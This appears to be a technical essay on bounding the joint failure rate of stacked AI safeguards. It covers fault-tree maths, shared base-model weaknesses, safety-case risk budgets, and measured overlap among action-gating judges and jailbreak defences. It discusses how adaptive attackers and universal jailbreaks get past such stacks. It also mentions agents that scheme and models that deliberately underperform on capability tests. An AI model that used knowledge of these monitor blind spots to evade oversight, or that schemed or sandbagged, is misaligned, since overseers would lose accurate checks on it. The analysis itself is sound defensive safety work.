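If A has a probability of 10%, and B and C have 20% each, each AND gate has limits of 0 and 10%. Working gate by gate therefore gives 0 to 20% for the top event. But only 10% of attackers have a verified account, so at most 10% can succeed. Writing the tree so that A appears once gives the right answer:

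A and (B or C)

The OR gate now has limits of 20% and 40%, and the AND gate above it has limits of 0 and 10%.

The wider interval is still valid, because Fréchet limits allow for every kind of dependence, including the kind that a shared event creates. It is too wide because it also allows for the impossible case where an attacker has the account on one route but not on another. With ten routes behind the same account check, and a jailbreak probability of at least 10% on each, the gate-by-gate upper limit would be 100%, while the correct limit would still be 10%.

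Multiplying gate probabilities, by contrast, can give an impossible result when the same event appears under both gates. In the tree (A or B) and (A or C), event A is enough to cause the harm by itself. With the same probabilities, treating the two OR gates as independent gives 7.8%, although A alone happens 10% of the time. The factored form, A or (B and C), gives the correct value for independent events, 13.6%. Calculating bounds gate by gate, without assuming independence, gives 0 to 30%, which contains that value. Factoring first raises the lower bound to 10%.

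A similar problem arises when the events are independent but their probabilities are uncertain. *Uncertainty handling in quantitative BDD-based fault-tree analysis by interval computation* (Jacob, Dubois and Cardoso, 2011) gives an example with two events, one with a probability a of 30–80% and the other with a probability b of 40–60%. The probability that at least one occurs is a + b − ab. Substituting the ranges separately each time a letter appears gives 22% to 128%, because the calculation can use a high value of a in one place and a low value in another. Rewriting the formula as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where each letter appears once, gives the exact range of 58% to 92%.

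Factoring can't always remove the repetition. For example, a stack that needs flags from two of its three layers to block a request fails when:

(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

With failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% for A, B and C, working gate by gate gives an upper limit of 5% + 5% + 8% = 18%. Factoring out A lowers this to 13%, but B and C still appear twice. Salako's formula for voting rules gives the exact limit, 11.5%. Since every correct way of writing the tree gives valid limits, an analyst can try several and keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

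Linear programming finds the exact limits for any tree. Its unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of events happening or not happening, so three events give eight unknowns. These must be at least zero, add up to 100% and match the known failure rates. The program then finds the largest and smallest total probability for the combinations that cause the top event. The number of unknowns doubles with each added event, so a tree with 30 basic events has more than a billion.

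### A base model behind every layer

Developers may build several safeguards from the same base model. If that model doesn't recognise a harmful request in an obscure encoding, the assistant may answer it and both classifiers may pass it. The base model's failure then belongs in the tree as an event of its own, M, which appears under every layer. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the layers' other failures, the stack fails when:

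(M or F₁) and (M or F₂) and (M or F₃)

Factoring gives M or (F₁ and F₂ and F₃), so the shared event M can cause the top event without satisfying the AND gate, and the top event is at least as likely as M.

Eslamimehr gives a formula for this structure in Proposition 4 of SAGE. Suppose that the shared event has probability at most γ and that, when it doesn't happen, the layers fail independently with probabilities of at most ε₁, ε₂, …, εₙ. Then:

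Pr(all n layers fail) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

The proof assumes the worst when the shared event happens, namely that every layer fails, and multiplies the failure rates otherwise. With a shared event of 1% and the running example's rates, the result is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004, or 1.04%. (The earlier figure of 1.03% came from counting the shared failures as part of the 5%, 10% and 8%. Here those rates apply only to the other 99% of requests.)

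Improving the layers barely changes the result:

| Stack | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| Shared event at 1%, layers at 5%, 10% and 8% | 1.040% |
| With a fourth layer at 30% | 1.012% |
| With all three layers' rates halved instead | 1.005% |
| With the shared event's probability halved instead | 0.540% |

To show that the joint failure rate is at most δ under this model, a developer has to show that γ is at most δ and that the product of the layers' failure rates is at most (δ − γ)/(1 − γ). Two layers that each miss 10% are enough to meet a target of 2% when there is a shared event with a probability of 1%. If the target is 0.5%, no number of layers is enough unless the developer makes the shared event rarer.

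Eslamimehr uses this result to argue for layers from different vendors, with different training data and different kinds of input. If the third layer in the example didn't use the base model and failed independently of everything else, the joint failure rate would be about 0.12%. If the dependence between that layer and the other two is unknown, the rate could still be 1.5%, because the third layer might miss everything that gets past them.

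With the shared event drawn separately, the calculation still relies on the independence assumption, but only for requests on which the base model works. Without that assumption, the joint failure rate in the original example is between 1% and 5.95%, so the stack could still fail at almost six times the rate the formula gives. The layers might share a second weakness that nobody has added to the tree, such as training on the same known jailbreaks.

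### Dividing a risk budget

A developer may instead start with a maximum probability for the top event and divide it among the branches. At an OR gate, this works however the branches depend on each other, as it did for the false-refusal target.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft safety case that divides a budget this way. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this one, a fictional company called RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The chance that the agent causes unacceptable harm, which includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million, must be below 1 in 10,000 over three months.

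They allocate 1 in 20,000 to harms that involve human malice and 1 in 20,000 to all other harms. They split the second allocation equally, with 1 in 40,000 each for mistakes and scheming. In scheming, the agent secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions.

Barrett and colleagues justify adding the allocations by assigning every harm scenario to exactly one branch, with mixed cases going to the branch of their dominant cause. The sum would still be an upper limit if some scenarios belonged to two branches, because counting them twice would only make it more cautious. But a scenario that belonged to no branch would be missing from the budget. This could happen in practice under the assignment rule if, for instance, an outsider manipulated an agent that was already scheming, and the misuse and scheming teams each left the case to the other. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge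 that they haven't tested the rule on mixed cases.

The next split also needs work. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through the agent's direct actions on company systems. The draft gives the code pathway the whole allocation for scheming, 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for direct actions. The draft notes that the allocations at this level have not been set.

No comparable division is safe at an AND gate. The code pathway has three protections: the agent may be unable to scheme, reviewers and automated tools may catch harmful code, and physical limits on the robot may prevent an injury. Harm requires all three to fail. If the failures were independent and equally likely, each protection could fail about 1 time in 34 (2.9%) without exceeding the harm budget of 1 in 40,000. But if the protections always failed together, harm would also occur 2.9% of the time, about 1,170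 times as often as the budget allows.

If the dependence between the protections is unknown, one of them must meet the 1 in 40,000 target alone. According to the draft, the figure for the three protections together still needs justification. The draft also gives no required detection rate for code review, because that rate depends on how the protections combine.

A developer can divide the budget among layers if each layer's share applies only to cases that got past the earlier layers. For example, three layers meet the target if the first misses 1 case in 34, the second misses 1 in 34 of those, and the third misses 1 in 34 of what remains. Because these rates are conditional, the developer can multiply them without assuming that the layers are independent.

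This doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of testing needed. Showing with 95% confidence that the third layer misses fewer than 1 in 34 cases takes 101 trials without a miss, all on cases that got past the first two layers. If those two layers exactly meet their allocations, the developer needs about 118,000 initial cases to find 101 that reach the third. Testing a single layer against the full 1 in 40,000 target takes about 120,000 cases.

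The saving comes from creating the later cases directly. For example, RobotCorp's engineers could load defective code onto a robot in a test cell instead of waiting for it to get through review. But the defects must resemble those that review would miss. If the engineers use obvious defects, the test may exclude the failures that the physical limits handle worst.

The RobotCorp case also has an event that belongs in two branches. Its code review relies on several automated tools with different detection methods, and Barrett and colleagues warn that tools with the same blind spots would catch no more than a single tool. The agent may have helped write those tools, which could give them the same blind spots, but this possibility appears in a separate branch about the evidence for the safety case. An analyst who treated the two branches separately would miss the connection. To account for it,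 Barrett and colleagues count only tools that the agent didn't work on towards the required diversity.

### How published risk models combine attack steps

In the methodology that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, an attack path succeeds only if every step succeeds, and its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. If an attacker has several alternative paths, the methodology assumes that they are independent and calculates the chance that at least one succeeds:

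1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₖ)

When two paths share a step, Murray and colleagues calculate that step directly instead of combining the paths' totals, which avoids the problem with repeated events. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on the events that lead to it. A common cause, such as the attacker's skill, can then appear as a single event that affects several steps.

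The methodology also has a CHOICE gate for alternatives that an attacker can't combine. For example, an attacker might smuggle data out through covert network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB drive, but not both. Suppose 70% of attackers choose the network and succeed 40% of the time, while 30% choose the insider and succeed 60% of the time. The overall success rate is 28% + 18% = 46%. An OR gate with independent inputs would give 76%, the success rate if every attacker could try both.

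Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the methodology to nine kinds of cyberattack. They asked experts to estimate each step's chance of success given that the previous step had succeeded, rather than its average success rate.

The difference can be large. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is then 50%.

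| Number of steps | Multiplying the average rates | Conditioning on the previous step | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 33.6% | 36.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 17.4% |

Conditioning each step on the previous one corrects most of the error for the three-step attack, but still gives less than half the true rate for ten steps. This is because an attacker who has completed all of the first nine steps is more likely to be skilled than one known only to have completed the ninth. The paper argues that conditioning on the previous step is enough because the attack fails if any step fails. That is correct if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. Experts may well assume when they answer that the attacker has completed all the earlier steps, but the question should state this.

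The cyber models assume that alternative techniques within a step succeed or fail independently. This assumption matters less, because with two techniques it can understate the chance that at least one works by a factor of at most 4/3. If the same skill helps with both techniques, the assumption probably overstates that chance.

The models also multiply the chance of success by the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. Murray and colleagues say they don't model how the number of attackers varies with the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Suppose there are either 10 attackers with a 1% chance of success or 100 with a 10% chance, and both cases are equally likely. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is 5.05, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives 3.03.

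They also identify a common cause that could affect every model built with the methodology. If capability tests underestimate an AI system, perhaps because the system deliberately performs badly, the estimated risk may be too low for every kind of attack. Adding more attack scenarios wouldn't correct this, since they would use the same test results.

Murray and colleagues also make no allowance at the OR gates for attack paths they haven't modelled, and they don't claim to have found every path. Even an upper limit that holds under any dependence covers only the branches in the tree.

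### Testing the whole stack at once

The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have got past the safeguards or because they use a modified open model. The cyber models therefore have no AND gate for the developer's safeguards, so unknown dependence between those safeguards doesn't affect their estimates.

Clymer and colleagues include safeguards in their May 2025 safety case without multiplying the layers' miss rates. Their red team attacks refusal training and the classifiers together, so the results already include any overlap between those layers' misses. Clymer and colleagues count account bans separately, by adding time to the red team's hours.

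The safety case then converts this effort into risk. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 harmful requests and can use two answers a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 50 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 80 as they would have had on day 30 with an unprotected model. The developer combines this delay with experts' estimates of how long novices would keep trying. In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk because some novices give up before they get all the answers they need.

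Clymer and colleagues assume that different novices' attempts are independent. The assumption affects the chance of several successes in the same year, but not the expected number of successes. If somebody published a jailbreak that worked on every request, many attempts could succeed together.

Clymer and colleagues simulate that case with a jailbreak that suddenly stops all the safeguards from working, the same kind of shared event as in Eslamimehr's formula. They calculate how long the developer would have to respond, rather than how likely the event is. With their example settings, risk passes the acceptable level three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer who can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month has enough time. This depends on attacks taking a long time to complete. They acknowledge that a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone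 cause large-scale harm within a few days.

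## Where measured safeguard stacks fall within the limits

Three studies from August and October 2026 counted how often layers or components fail together. The joint failure rates ranged from near the independence value to near the upper limit. In one study, some were slightly above the upper limit because the individual rates and the joint rate came from different inputs.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five layers that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out, for example to stop it from deleting a production database. One layer has 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four are chat models acting as judges: Claude Haiku, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.5. The Fréchet limits must hold for the layers' failure rates because all five gave verdicts on the same 560 actions that they should have blocked.

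The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions, and Opus missed 10.5%. They missed the same action 7 times, or 1.3% of all actions, which is close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Haiku also missed 10.5%, but it and Opus missed 29 of the same actions, or 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence. The interval for the joint miss rate is 0 to 10.5% for both pairs, so the individual miss rates alone can't show that Haiku and Opus miss the same action four times as often as the rule layer and Opus do.

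Seven joint misses are too few to prove that the rule layer and Opus fail independently. The 95% range for their joint miss rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the rate expected under independence. Yang set a test for independence before collecting the new verdicts of the three Claude judges, and none of the four pairings of the rule layer with a judge passed it. The test therefore detected no dependence in these pairs, but it didn't establish independence. For Haiku and Opus, the range is 3.5% to 7.4%, which clearly excludes the rate expected under independence.

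### Three to five layers on the same actions

A gate can also refer an action to a human reviewer. Yang's strict definition counts a referral as a miss because the gate hasn't stopped the action. The strict miss rates are 13.9% for the rule layer, 9.8% for GPT-5.5, 13.6% for Haiku, 10.9% for Opus and 19.1% for Sonnet. These rates give the following intervals for the larger stacks.

| Stack | Independence value | Fréchet limits | Measured joint failure rate | Joint misses |
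|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 0.28% | 0–10.9% | 5.7% | 32 |
| All four judges | 0.028% | 0–9.8% | 3.4% | 19 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 0.004% | 0–9.8% | 0.36% | 2 |

The three Claude judges fail together at about 20 times the rate expected under independence, and about half the upper limit. With GPT-5.5 added, the measured rate is about 120 times the independence value. Adding the rule layer brings the joint failure rate close to zero, but that estimate rests on only two joint misses. Its 95% range is about 0.04% to 1.3%, and even the lower end is 11 times the independence value.

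Most of that excess comes from dependence among the judges. The rule layer missed 2 of the 19 actions that got past all four judges, or 10.5%, which is similar to its 13.9% miss rate on all the actions. Multiplying the judges' measured joint miss rate by the rule layer's overall miss rate gives 0.47%, close to the 0.36% measured for the full stack. More generally, a developer could measure similar layers together and multiply only where there is evidence of independence. The evidence here is weak because, with only 19 actions, the rule layer's true miss rate on such actions could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%.

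Individual failure rates would also have led the developer to add the wrong layer. Suppose the developer starts with the three Claude judges, which let 32 actions through, and can add one more layer. The rule layer stops 28 of those 32 actions, while GPT-5.5 stops only 13. But the developer would choose GPT-5.5 based on individual failure rates, because it misses fewer actions overall than the rule layer. Adding GPT-5.5 also lowers the upper limit from 10.9% to 9.8%, while adding the rule layer leaves it unchanged.

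Improving a layer may have no effect on the stack. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught none of the actions that got past any group of three judges, because at least one judge in each group already caught each action that the new rules did.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses a stack's joint failure rate as a number of **multiplication-equivalent layers**. This is the number of independent layers that would give the same joint rate if each failed at the geometric mean of the real layers' failure rates:

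number of equivalent layers = ln(joint failure rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the failure rates)

Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5% and jointly miss 5.2%, so together they are equivalent to ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3, independent layers. The rule layer and Opus are equivalent to about 2.1. A pair can exceed 2 if its joint miss rate is below the product of its two individual miss rates.

A stack's score is lowest at the upper Fréchet limit. For two equally good layers, that lowest score is 1, which means the second layer adds nothing, but for unequal layers it is higher. If one layer misses 5% of cases and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses, the second adds nothing, yet the pair scores 1.62. Yang therefore reports each stack's lowest possible score beside its actual score. A crude set of 50 rules, which missed 86% of the actions, scored at least 1.9 when paired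 with each judge, but the lowest possible score for those pairs was above 1.8.

Under the strict definition, any two of the four judges are worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, with minimums of 1.02 to 1.17. The rule layer and one judge are worth 1.86 to 2.09, with minimums of 1.01 to 1.09. All four judges together are worth only 1.65 layers, and all five layers are worth 2.77.

Judges from different vendors made little difference. A DeepSeek judge and GPT-5.5 are together worth 1.26 layers on the 431 actions they both judged, about the same as two Claude models. For these judges, separate vendors would therefore be weak evidence of independence, though frameworks such as R-BED accept them as part of a case for it. A different mechanism (pattern matching instead of a chat model) was associated with much less overlap, but only one rule layer in the study can support the comparison.

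The pattern was more stable than the failure rates. In the main test, an older version of Opus, which Yang had not requested, answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions. When Yang repeated the test with the versions of the three Claude judges fixed, the Sonnet judge, now an older version, missed 21 actions instead of 95, not counting referrals. Under the strict definition, pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule layer with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18.

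### Referrals and pooled test sets

Counting referrals to a human as catches rather than misses can greatly change the upper limit. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions. If the reviewer stops all of them, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% of the actions instead of 9.8%, and the lower rate becomes the upper limit for any stack that includes it. The four judges' joint miss rate also falls, from 3.4% to 0.9%. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show which figures would apply in practice. A developer should use the lower figures only after measuring what reviewers do with the referrals.

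The pooled rates also hide large differences between three collections of test actions. The rule layer missed about 6% of the actions in two collections but 53% in the third, which covers cloud systems, databases and other areas that its rules weren't written for. Under the strict definition, the share of actions that both the rule layer and GPT-5.5 missed was 8.0% in the third collection (7 of 87) and 0.6% in the other two (3 of 473), compared with a pooled rate of 1.8%.

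All three collections come from the project that built the rule layer. Its developers tuned the rules on one collection and added rules when actions in another exposed gaps. Yang therefore also tested the rule layer and the Claude judges on risky shell commands from RedCode-Exec, a collection by a different team. Of 558 commands, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407.

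These miss rates are high enough that the lower limit is above zero. Of the 558 commands, the rule layer and the best judge must both miss at least 431 + 336 − 558 = 209, or 37%, and can both miss at most 336, or 60%. Pairs that included the rule layer scored slightly less than halfway from complete overlap to independence, so they were less independent than in the main test, where they were nearly independent. They still overlapped less than pairs of judges did.

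For false alarms, Yang gives enough detail to check one pair at an OR gate. The rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, including 6 that both flagged, so together they would block 28, or 11.4%. The Fréchet limits are 6.9% and 13.8%, and the independence value is 13.3%. The two layers' misses showed no detectable dependence, so a developer can't assume that layers that miss different harmful actions also wrongly flag different harmless ones. But six shared false alarms are too few to say how common this is.

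### Two instances of one model

The strongest overlap comes from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, which tested two AI agents on 6,000 ordinary retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Both agents ran the same model, Mistral Small, and fixed code scored their work.

The first agent failed on 39.4% of the tasks and the second on 37.2%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90%.

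| Gate | Independence value | Fréchet limits | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both agents fail | 14.6% | 0–37.2% | 36.3% |
| OR: at least one agent fails | 61.9% | 39.4–76.6% | 40.3% |

The failures are almost nested, since only 52 of the second agent's 2,229 failures were on tasks where the first agent succeeded. The pair counts as about 1.06 layers on Yang's scale, so a second instance of the model would add very little as a check on the first. The same overlap helps in a chain where both must succeed, which works 59.7% of the time instead of the 38.1% expected if their failures were independent.

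Some of the overlap may arise because the second agent received the first one's output, and a bad handoff can make the next step fail. In a separate test, agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. Two instances of Mistral Small still failed together on more than 80% of the tasks where either failed, so handoffs can't explain all of the overlap.

Replacing the second agent with a model from another vendor lowered the shared proportion from 90% to 79%. Using a smaller model from the same vendor lowered it to 74%, but this doesn't show that the smaller model is the better partner. The smaller model failed on 50.8% of the tasks and its partner on 39.3%, so the proportion couldn't have been higher than 77% even if the smaller model had failed on every task that its partner failed on. Both replacements reduced the dependence compared with two instances of one model when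 measured by the odds ratio, which is less affected by the failure rates. Changing the vendor as well as the model gave no consistent advantage in this experiment. Yang's judges, which are all different models, show much the same pattern.

### False refusals that no single layer causes

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured seven jailbreak defences around two older open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. The defences are two filters that look for unusual text, two probes that read the model's internal activations, a guard model that judges requests and answers, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and an aggregator that runs several altered copies of a request and takes a majority vote. The results below are for Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

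The researchers ran each defence alone and then all seven together on two sets of harmless requests. They counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a defence blocked the request or the model declined it.

| | 100 requests matched to harmful ones | 400 requests from OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates of the seven defences | 8–39% | 16–86% |
| Fréchet limits for the OR gate | 39–100% | 86–100% |
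| Refused with at least one defence running alone | 60% | 90% |
| Independence value | 81% | 97% |
| Refused by the assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

On the first set, the assembled stack refuses 83% of requests, which is within the Fréchet limits and two points above the 81% that independence predicts. However, the defences do not make their mistakes independently. When run separately, they refuse only 60 of the 100 requests between them. The assembled stack refuses those 60 and another 23 that no defence refuses alone. These additional refusals almost offset the effect of the overlap, so a developer who had only the totals might wrongly conclude that the mistakes are independent.

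The 23 additional refusals mean that an OR gate with seven inputs is the wrong tree for this stack. Two of the defences change how the model generates its answer. The system prompt changes the context in which the model reads the request, and the aggregator replaces the request with altered copies. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the two defences together can cause refusals that neither causes alone. A correct tree would need another input for these refusals, and testing the seven defences separately can't measure how often they occur.

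Some of the overlap between the defences comes from the model itself. Vicuna refuses 8 of the 100 requests even with no defence running. Those refusals count towards the rate of every defence that leaves its answers unchanged, including both text filters, which block none of the harmless requests. To find out how the defences depend on each other, an analyst should put the model's own refusals in the tree once, as a separate event.

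The Llama 2 results provide no information about dependence, because the model refuses half of the 100 matched harmless requests without any defence, and the assembled stack refuses all of them.

### Attack rates above the upper limit

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each defence separately and then four pairs as working systems. Each figure below comes from 300 attempts (three runs on the same 100 harmful requests). An attempt succeeds if it gets a harmful answer. The success rates are so high that every pair's AND interval excludes zero.

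| Pair | Success against each defence alone | Fréchet limits | Both separate attacks succeed | Success against the assembled pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two text filters | 72%, 74% | 46–72% | 65% | 72.3% |
| Two probes | 73%, 75% | 48–73% | 67% | 74.7% |
| Probe and system prompt | 73%, 75% | 48–73% | 67% | 75.7% |
| Text filter and aggregator | 74%, 65% | 39–65% | 59% | 65.7% |

All four assembled pairs let through a higher share of attacks than their stronger member did alone, by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points. This would be impossible if the rates came from the same inputs and the defences behaved the same way alone and together.

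Sampling error could account for each of these differences, so they don't show that the true rates exceed the limits. The 95% ranges for the assembled pairs extend about five points in each direction, and all four include the upper limit. The uncertainty about other harmful requests is larger, because the three runs repeat the same 100 requests. Two runs against the undefended model have a correlation of 0.62. If runs against a pair are as strongly correlated, the correction for families of related prompts reduces the 300 attempts to the equivalent of about 134 independent ones, which makes the ranges about 1.5 times as wide.

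However, they could do so without contradiction, because the experiment doesn't meet the conditions for the limits. The upper limit relies on the fact that any prompt that gets past both defences also gets past the stronger one. In this experiment, every test used the same harmful requests, but the attacker searched for a new prompt for each defence and each pair. The search against the first text filter might fail to find a working prompt for some request, while the search against the pair finds one. That prompt would have got past the first filter too, but nobody tried it there.

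The attacker's luck varies between runs, which also makes the safeguards look stronger in separate tests than in the stack. For each pair, the two separate attacks both succeed on 59% to 67% of attempts, 7 to 9 points below the rate for the assembled pair. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this gap, but it could arise without any interaction between the defences. Attacks on the undefended model succeed 74% of the time. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the standard formula for two events implies that two separate runs both succeed on only about 67% of requests. An analyst who treated these runs as tests of two safeguards would conclude that the pair stops 33% of attacks, when there are no safeguards and the model resists 26%.

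Combining the defences can also change what they do, as it did for false refusals. This could affect the pairs that include the system prompt or the aggregator. It is not a plausible explanation for the two text filters' excess, which is the smallest at 0.3 points, because both filters only inspect the prompt and neither changes what the other receives.

The researchers also ran all seven defences on one shared set of 800 attack prompts, where the limits do apply. The first text filter and one of the probes blocked none of the prompts, so attacks succeeded against each of them, and against both together, 73.5% of the time, the same rate as for the undefended model. The joint rate was exactly at the upper limit, but it doesn't reveal a shared blind spot in the usual sense, because neither defence had any effect. A developer who measures joint failures should therefore also test the model without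 safeguards on the same inputs.

The larger stacks fall below their upper limits, as the next table shows. These limits are only nominal because the rates in the table also come from separate attacks.

| Stack | Independence value | Nominal Fréchet limits | Success against the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six defences, without the guard model | 14% | 0–65% | 57% |
| All seven defences | 0.4% | 0–3% | 2.3% |

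Six defences together stopped somewhat more attacks than the best one alone, but far fewer than expected from multiplying their individual failure rates. Nearly all the reduction in successful attacks came from adding the guard model, which let through only 3% of attacks when used alone.

That 3% applies to only one kind of attack. A second kind succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the search effort. The two kinds are inputs to an OR gate because an attacker can try both. At least one succeeded in 64 of the 300 paired attempts, or 21%. The guard model's own rate would therefore support an upper limit of about 21% for the stack, not 3%, against an attacker who can use either kind. That limit would cover only these two kinds of attack.

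On Llama 2, none of the 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded. Without the guard model, the success rate was 6.3%, again slightly above the 5.3% for the strongest single defence. These rates correspond to 19 and 16 successes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What carries over to frontier safeguards

Dependence varies with the test set as well as with the safeguards, partly because some cases are hard for several safeguards at once. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to shared difficulty, depending on how a miss is defined and which layers are used to measure difficulty. In the jailbreak study, the average correlation between defences other than the guard model falls from 0.585 to 0.171 after allowing for how easily each harmful request succeeds against the undefended model. A test set with a different mix of easy and hard cases would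 give a different joint failure rate for the same stack.

The near-independence of the rule layer and the judges is especially hard to extend to deliberate misuse, because nobody in Yang's test adapted to the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rule layer misses every such action, so the stack catches only what its judges catch.

The jailbreak study included an adaptive attacker, but only on two models with 7 billion parameters and in single-turn conversations. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that their results don't establish the same structure for frontier models, proprietary stacks, longer conversations or prompt injection. One of their probes blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the attack prompts on Vicuna. This result doesn't show how often OpenAI's activation classifiers fail, or whether they fail on the same requests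 as the other layers around GPT-6 Astra.

None of the three studies tested account enforcement, vetted access, or OpenAI's claim that training refusals separately from classifiers makes the two less correlated. The results for chat-model judges are a reason to check whether a reasoning monitor and the assistant it monitors miss the same requests, particularly if both come from the same base model, but they don't provide a correlation that a developer could use instead.

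Joint failures are also harder to measure when safeguards are good. Attacks on the undefended Llama 2 succeeded only about 15% of the time, and the correlation between pairs of runs varied too widely, from 0.17 to 0.50, to serve as a baseline. A strong stack needs a much larger test than the one on 560 actions, where even zero joint misses would have left an upper bound of about 0.5% on the joint miss rate.
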